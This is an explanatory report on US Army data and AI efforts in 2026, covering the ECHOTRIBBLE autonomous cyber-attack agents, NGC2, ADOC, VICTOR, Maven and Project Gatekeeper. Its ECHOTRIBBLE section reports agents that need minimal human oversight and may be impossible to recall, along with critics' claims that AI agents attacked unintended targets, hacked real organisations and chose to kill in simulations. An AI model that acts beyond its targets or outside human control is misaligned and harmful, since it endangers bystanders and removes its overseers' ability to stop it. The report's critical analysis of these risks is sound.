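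ARCYBER told the contractors that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It said neutralising could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". That is vague for a weapon, because deleting a threat could mean removing hostile software from a computer, which defenders do every day, but it might also cover wiping an enemy's own files. Whether the agent deletes something or disables it temporarily also matters, because a temporary effect does less harm if the agent has picked the wrong computer.

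The programme is at an early stage, and some of it has been public from the start. ARCYBER's technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), which run the effort together, held an event for industry in Augusta on June 24, 2026. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses CFIC's public records to trace the selection process. The event drew 43 people from 29 organisations, including AWS and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 white papers, five presented in early October, and the assessment team picked one on October 8. As of October 20, CFIC had not named the company, and the contract was still to come.

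Slides from the June event gave the prototype's delivery date as about November 23, roughly six months after the start of work. The Army didn't choose a bid until October, so a company that needed the full six months could not deliver before spring 2027.

### How much control people would have

The Army would give the agents some "predefined triggers" that determine what to attack and where. It also wants them to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior", according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog summary of Biddle's article. The requirement that has caused the most concern, that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", is on CFIC's public event page, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on leaked documents.

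People would therefore make their main decisions before the agent started. They would also set Project Griffin's thresholds in advance, but Griffin's agents would act on the Army's own network, where staff could step in. On its page, CFIC also asks for a tool that works on systems with no outside connection. Staff might be unable to monitor or recall an agent there, which would leave them neither in the loop nor on the loop.

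These requirements seem to conflict with the human-in-the-loop rule that, as Ceder reported, Eubank described in October, though Eubank may have meant only the agents ARCYBER already runs.

### The critics' case

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He argued that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems other than their intended targets, and had been willing to kill in simulations.

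The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence for Krueger's first point, because agents being tested hacked real organisations. An agent built for attack could do more damage if it made the same mistake. The simulations are weaker evidence, because researchers often design them to force a harsh choice, and they can't show how often an agent would make that choice in real use. Krueger also founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably object to most designs for such a weapon.

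Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant and used to work in cybersecurity for the US government, worried that AI agents could harm bystanders. "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" he asked. If an enemy had hidden its control system in an American water utility, he said, an agent might take down the utility too. He added that many small businesses and infrastructure operators have no security staff.

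This may be the hardest objection for the Army to answer, because the agent could follow its instructions correctly and still do the harm. Software has caused this kind of harm before. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and badly disrupted the shipping firm Maersk. NotPetya did not use AI, so the danger comes with releasing any software that acts beyond its makers' control. A capable agent might be better than NotPetya at telling a target from a bystander, but the Army would have to show that before using it.

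William Marcellino studies military AI at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. He said that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He thought there was a real chance that, without well-built controls, such a system would pursue its goal in a way its operators didn't intend. But AI companies have found it difficult to restrict their own agents, which they can usually watch more closely than the Army could watch one inside an enemy's network.

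### The officials' case

ARCYBER did not respond to Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Armies rarely discuss their hacking tools, so it may have safeguards that it hasn't disclosed. The public knows about the requirement for minimal oversight but not what limits would apply.

Army officials have also argued more generally for speed. The handout for the Cyber Overmatch panel warned that powerful adversaries were "aggressively deploying advanced cyber and electronic warfare tools" against US and allied networks, and that the military had bought its own too slowly to keep up. DefenseScoop reported in its coverage of Project Griffin that hackers are also increasingly using AI.

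That is a strong argument for better defences, but a weaker one for ECHOTRIBBLE. Autonomous attack agents would protect the Army only if they stopped enemy attacks at their source or deterred an enemy from launching them. Officials have not publicly explained how the agents would do either. The handout doesn't claim that any adversary has deployed autonomous agents, and the mass attack in the Army's April exercise was hypothetical, as AFCEA reported.

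The Army might also want such agents for attack. In a war, it may need to disable systems that its hackers can't reach or control from outside, and software that makes its own decisions could be the only practical way to do that. This is probably the best military argument for ECHOTRIBBLE, but an agent that went wrong would also be hardest to stop under those conditions.

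## What are the Army's plans for data and AI, and how far have they got?

The Army has got further in connecting its data than in applying AI to it. By late 2026 two divisions had tested NGC2, the Army's shared data and software system, and larger formations were starting to receive parts of it. A small centre called ADOC was helping units get data from systems they couldn't reach. Most of the Army's AI projects were still prototypes, with few published results.

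### From the data plan to Project ARIA

In October 2022 the Army published a plan to make its data easy for commanders at every level to find and use. It evidently fell short. Nearly four years later Chiulli, the acting chief information officer, told the conference that the Army still had "hundreds, maybe even thousands" of systems to connect, AFCEA reported.

The Army started a separate plan for AI in March 2024. Its acquisition office began with a 100-day sprint to identify obstacles to adopting AI, according to Nextgov's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* (2024). The team trained some basic models, only to learn what rules and standards it would need later. By the end of June the Army had issued guidance on generative AI. It had also started serious work on Project Linchpin, a central service to supply AI to all its major programmes, according to the U.S.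 Army's *PEO Enterprise hot technology of 2025*.

A 500-day plan followed, which included "Break AI", to test algorithms before soldiers use them, and "Counter AI", to defend against an enemy's AI. Officials announced both at TechNet Augusta in August 2024, Breaking Defense reported. The Army hoped to be the first service with a formal, permanent programme specifically for AI by 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. The 500 days ended around the end of 2025, and there is little public record of what the plan achieved.

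By then the Army was trying something else. On September 16, 2025, Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, held a tabletop exercise with about 15 chief executives, whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion. It led to Project ARIA, short for Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence. U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes its three teams:

- Team Gray is building AI agents to help plan the Army's budget.
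- Team Black is building a "model armory". A soldier describes a need, and the armory supplies an AI model that can run without a network connection.
- Team Yellowstone is using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, so that the parts arrive before it breaks down. It started at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama.

Chiulli helped lead the project before becoming acting chief information officer. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge*, he said that AI for offices is the easier part because software suppliers can run the large models. Soldiers in the field may have only the computers they carry, so they will often have to use a smaller, weaker model.

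The Army said in March 2026 that ARIA was delivering solutions in months rather than years, but it doesn't appear to have published how many soldiers use the armory or how accurate the maintenance forecasts are. So far ARIA's most visible effect may be on how the Army works with companies, since the cyber exercise that led to Project Griffin followed the same pattern.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 applies to all the services. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for managing battles, and required the services to open their data to one another. It also called for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, whereas ARCYBER's agent builders chose to work without frontier models. The strategy's effect on the Army is hard to isolate, because ARIA and NGC2 were already under way.

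### What happens when a unit asks for data

The Army Data Operations Center (ADOC) opened at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland on April 3, 2026, as a six-month pilot under ARCYBER. Its first director, Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, called it "the 9-1-1 for the operational force" in Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026).

As an example of the problem, Kaloostian described an exercise from before the centre existed, in which data from the Army's intelligence platform reached the 4th Infantry Division late and disrupted its targeting. The division couldn't tell which system was causing the delay, so its staff had to investigate when they should have been running the battle. Officers in other units have had to find the owner of data they needed and then get permission.

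One request to ADOC was for data on maritime trends, which the Army doesn't normally handle. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, said a division can now ask ADOC to get such data from the Navy or another Pentagon agency, according to Federal News Network's *Army unleashes ‘master data brokers’ to break down sharing obstacles* (2026).

DefenseScoop's *Army’s new data operations center may stay ‘lean’ on people* (2026) describes how a request like that passes through three groups. The division files a ticket online or phones the centre. The Warfighter Engagement Cell, which is on call day and night, works out what the division needs and how urgent it is, putting real operations ahead of exercises. If the problem needs more work, engineers in the FINISH cell take over. For maritime data, they might have to find the most reliable source, get a connection through a firewall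 and convert the data into a form the division's software can read. The Data Management Cell then records the solution for the next unit that asks.

In about its first eight weeks, ADOC received 68 tickets, including at least one in support of the war with Iran and an early one from the Surgeon General's office. That is little more than one a day for a staff of 25, but officials expected many more tickets and wanted AI agents to take over routine work such as scheduling interviews and searching old tickets.

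By November some of this automation was running. Chad Nash, ADOC's deputy, said that problems that had taken "maybe two months" at the beginning now took days (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). He gave no average and did not separate the effect of AI from that of practice. A team that writes down its solutions should get faster even without AI, and some later tickets may have been easier.

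The Army had planned to decide ADOC's future by October 1, 2026, but extended the pilot to October 1, 2027. Col. Reginald Evans, the current director, said the task force would recommend making ADOC permanent but needed time to create permanent posts, because its staff are on loan from other organisations. The extension suggests that the Army finds the centre useful, though it also lets the Army put off paying for it in full.

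ADOC can fix connections one at a time, but the Army wants to reduce the number that need fixing. It is asking companies, through an effort called Operation Jailbreak, to publish their application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands that let one program request data from another. The Army plans to list the APIs in a marketplace so that it can connect two products without going back to their makers. Markowitz said in the summer that this was at an early stage. Kaloostian thinks AI might eventually do all of ADOC's work, though not in the next two or three years.

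### How NGC2 works

NGC2 is the Army's main attempt to bring data and AI to units in the field. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with one shared set of data. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype, described its four layers to the conference by video, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*.

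The transport layer is the radios and other links that move data. The infrastructure layer brings the different feeds together on the unit's computers. The data layer puts them in a common form, and the application layer is the software that soldiers use. For example, if a drone films an enemy gun, a radio link carries the video to a server at the command post, where software might use AI to recognise the gun. The data layer records the gun's position once, and the position appears on the commander's map and in the program the artillery uses to plan its fire. With separate systems, someone might have to read the position from one screen and type it into another.

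NGC2 lets soldiers run AI applications, but much of its benefit would come from sharing accurate data, which doesn't require AI.

### Which units have it

The Army tested two versions of NGC2 from 2025. Anduril, a defence technology company, led the version for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led the other for the 25th. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Lockheed now helps put Anduril's product into use.

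A single data layer should make NGC2 easier to extend to new units, but it also makes the Army depend on one company for the layer that every application needs. Published APIs would reduce that risk, because a competitor could at least see what it had to replace.

In Augusta, Joseph Welch, who heads the Army's command and control purchasing, announced that later in the year NGC2 would go to I Corps, which is based in Washington state and focuses on the Pacific. He also said the Army would keep developing the system with the two test divisions, award contracts for the parts it wanted to keep and look for ways to give other units the cloud-based part, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). A related effort, C2NOW, replaces older field communications with mobile networks.

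In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the two lower layers, transport and infrastructure, to replace a network that the Army began fielding in 2004. I Corps was to get all four layers, starting with software in October, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026).

In October, the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue work on the data layer. It also awarded contracts to nine other companies, which will share $93.6 million over a year to build applications. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists the nine companies.

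The pace of the rollout now depends on Congress. I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout the formation by the end of fiscal year 2027, but its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, said this would depend on the resources available, which he doesn't decide. *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) gives the Army's NGC2 request for that year as $904 million, while other outlets put it at about $4 billion. The larger figure may cover more equipment, but the articles don't explain the difference. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering holding back half the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked.

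### What the desert test showed

The biggest test so far took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Nearly 9,000 soldiers took part, and Welch counted more than 2,000 fire missions (orders to artillery and similar weapons). Ellis said one leader saw a 60% increase in the volume of fire, and that the division took less than four minutes to process each target.

Ellis did not name the earlier exercise used for the 60% comparison, and the volume of fire doesn't measure how much a unit hits. Ellis credited better use of data for the rise but said the leader didn't know its exact cause. The four-minute figure would be more informative alongside the time the same division took with its old equipment.

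DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is one of the better independent accounts, because the publication sent a reporter to the desert for four days. Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also said that connections dropped fairly often, some applications lacked data they needed and equipment overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

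Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders had the vendors change it.

Heat is probably easier to fix than jamming. In April and May, an Army research team tested the 4th Infantry Division's network with a small device that plugs into a vehicle's communications cables and imitates jamming without transmitting anything. Reports from soldiers about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds, according to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026). The soldiers clearly got a lot of practice, but Feeney doesn't say how much of the time NGC2 stayed connected.

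The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" at the end of the July test, but Ellis's phrase, "ready but not done", fits the evidence better. Welch said software for higher headquarters was easier to provide than radios and computers for small units, which suggests that the soldiers closest to the enemy may wait longest for a reliable version.

### The security memo

An enemy who got into NGC2 could learn where American units were and what they planned to attack. On September 5, 2025, Chiulli, then chief technology officer in the chief information officer's office, signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. It read, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and also stated that the Army couldn't verify the software. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the memo at length.

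Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed checking. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access, so the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

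Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which was a narrower claim because the memo covered the whole system. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's boss, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the risks.

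These replies are plausible, since early prototypes often have security holes and the Army ordered the review to find them. But missing access controls and logs are basic faults in a system that holds secrets, and Chiulli had less reason than the contractors to play them down.

The Army has since tightened its checks. Officials told Axios that by August 2026 every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before use, and that ARCYBER had tested the system's defences over the previous year. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. That is progress for a system that once kept no record of its users. But the Army doesn't appear to have published a second assessment that addresses the memo point by point.

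### VICTOR and Maven

In Augusta, Paul Reese of the Army's Combined Arms Center described two other AI systems. VICTOR is a phone app that answers soldiers' questions from the Army's own manuals and reports. A company commander preparing for jungle training could ask how other units had used drones there and get a short answer, without searching several websites. Reese said the Army had identified more than 1,600 databases and was starting to load them that week, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026).

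A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing VICTOR in August, and the Army aimed to release it more widely in the autumn. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) promises "instant answers" but doesn't discuss wrong answers. With so many sources, some will be out of date or contradict each other, so VICTOR will need to show soldiers where each answer came from.

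The Army also wants VICTOR to detect when many soldiers are not following official doctrine. Reese suggested that this might lead the Army to change the doctrine. People would make that decision and would have to work out whether the soldiers had found a better method or just didn't know the doctrine.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is further along. It analyses images, video and other battlefield data to help staff see what is happening and decide faster. The Army's V Corps used it as a "digital spotter" in a 2026 exercise on defending NATO's eastern flank, according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. Reese said the Army was also putting Maven into its staff college so captains and majors could learn it before their units received it.

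### Tokens and rules

Chiulli told the conference that demand for tokens exceeded supply, and that other leaders joked about having to come to him for them. The Army has over a million people, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do.

Some invented numbers show the difference. If a million people each used 20,000 tokens a day at $5 per million tokens, the Army would pay $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year. If each also had an agent that used five million tokens a day, the agents would add about $9 billion a year. The Army could lower the bill with cheaper models, but it would still have to decide which jobs are worth using an agent for. Chiulli said his office was starting to work out which problems to apply AI to.

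He also wants to rewrite the Army's policies as a sort of user manual, so that a soldier who searches for "How do I use AI?" gets a usable answer. He told GovCIO Media & Research that individual commanders should decide on some uses of AI agents, while the Army would rule out automatic use of agents for others. That would let commanders adapt to local conditions, but two units could end up giving the same agent very different powers.

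### Project Gatekeeper

Companies also complain about how long the Army takes to approve software. A vendor usually needs an Authority to Operate, the formal permission to run a program on an Army network. Chiulli said some Army organisations wouldn't talk to a company without one. Moving code from a company's systems to the Army's can take months for some larger programmes.

Project Gatekeeper uses AI to speed this up. A company submits its code to an isolated environment, even before it has a contract, and AI scans it for security problems. The company can then fix any problems and resubmit. Chiulli wants a good product to get a "green check mark" within minutes, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*. The Army announced the launch on October 25, 2026.

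Officials said they weren't lowering security standards. A single monitored entrance should be safer than the improvised methods Chiulli said the Army had used before. But fast feedback also helps an attacker, who could keep changing malicious code until it passed. The Army would need to watch for repeated attempts and have people check the most sensitive software. It has not published how often the scanner misses a flaw.

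ARCYBER had already reported in March that its own ArCTIC platform cut approvals from months to hours (Wills, 2026, *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*). Vendors still faced long waits elsewhere in October, so a fast tool in one part of the Army doesn't necessarily help the rest.

### Training people to use it

Reese said that the Army was "rapidly trying to build classes" on its new systems. At the same conference, Pentagon officials unveiled an AI tool for cybersecurity training. In November the Pentagon made AI a required part of training for all its cybersecurity jobs. It was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. AI could make up for some of the missing staff, but existing staff, who are already covering the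 vacancies, will also have to find time for the courses.

The Army's instructors also have a deadline, as Reese expects everyone to get either C2NOW or NGC2 within 30 months of the conference (by about February 2029). Companies will keep changing the software while soldiers are learning it.
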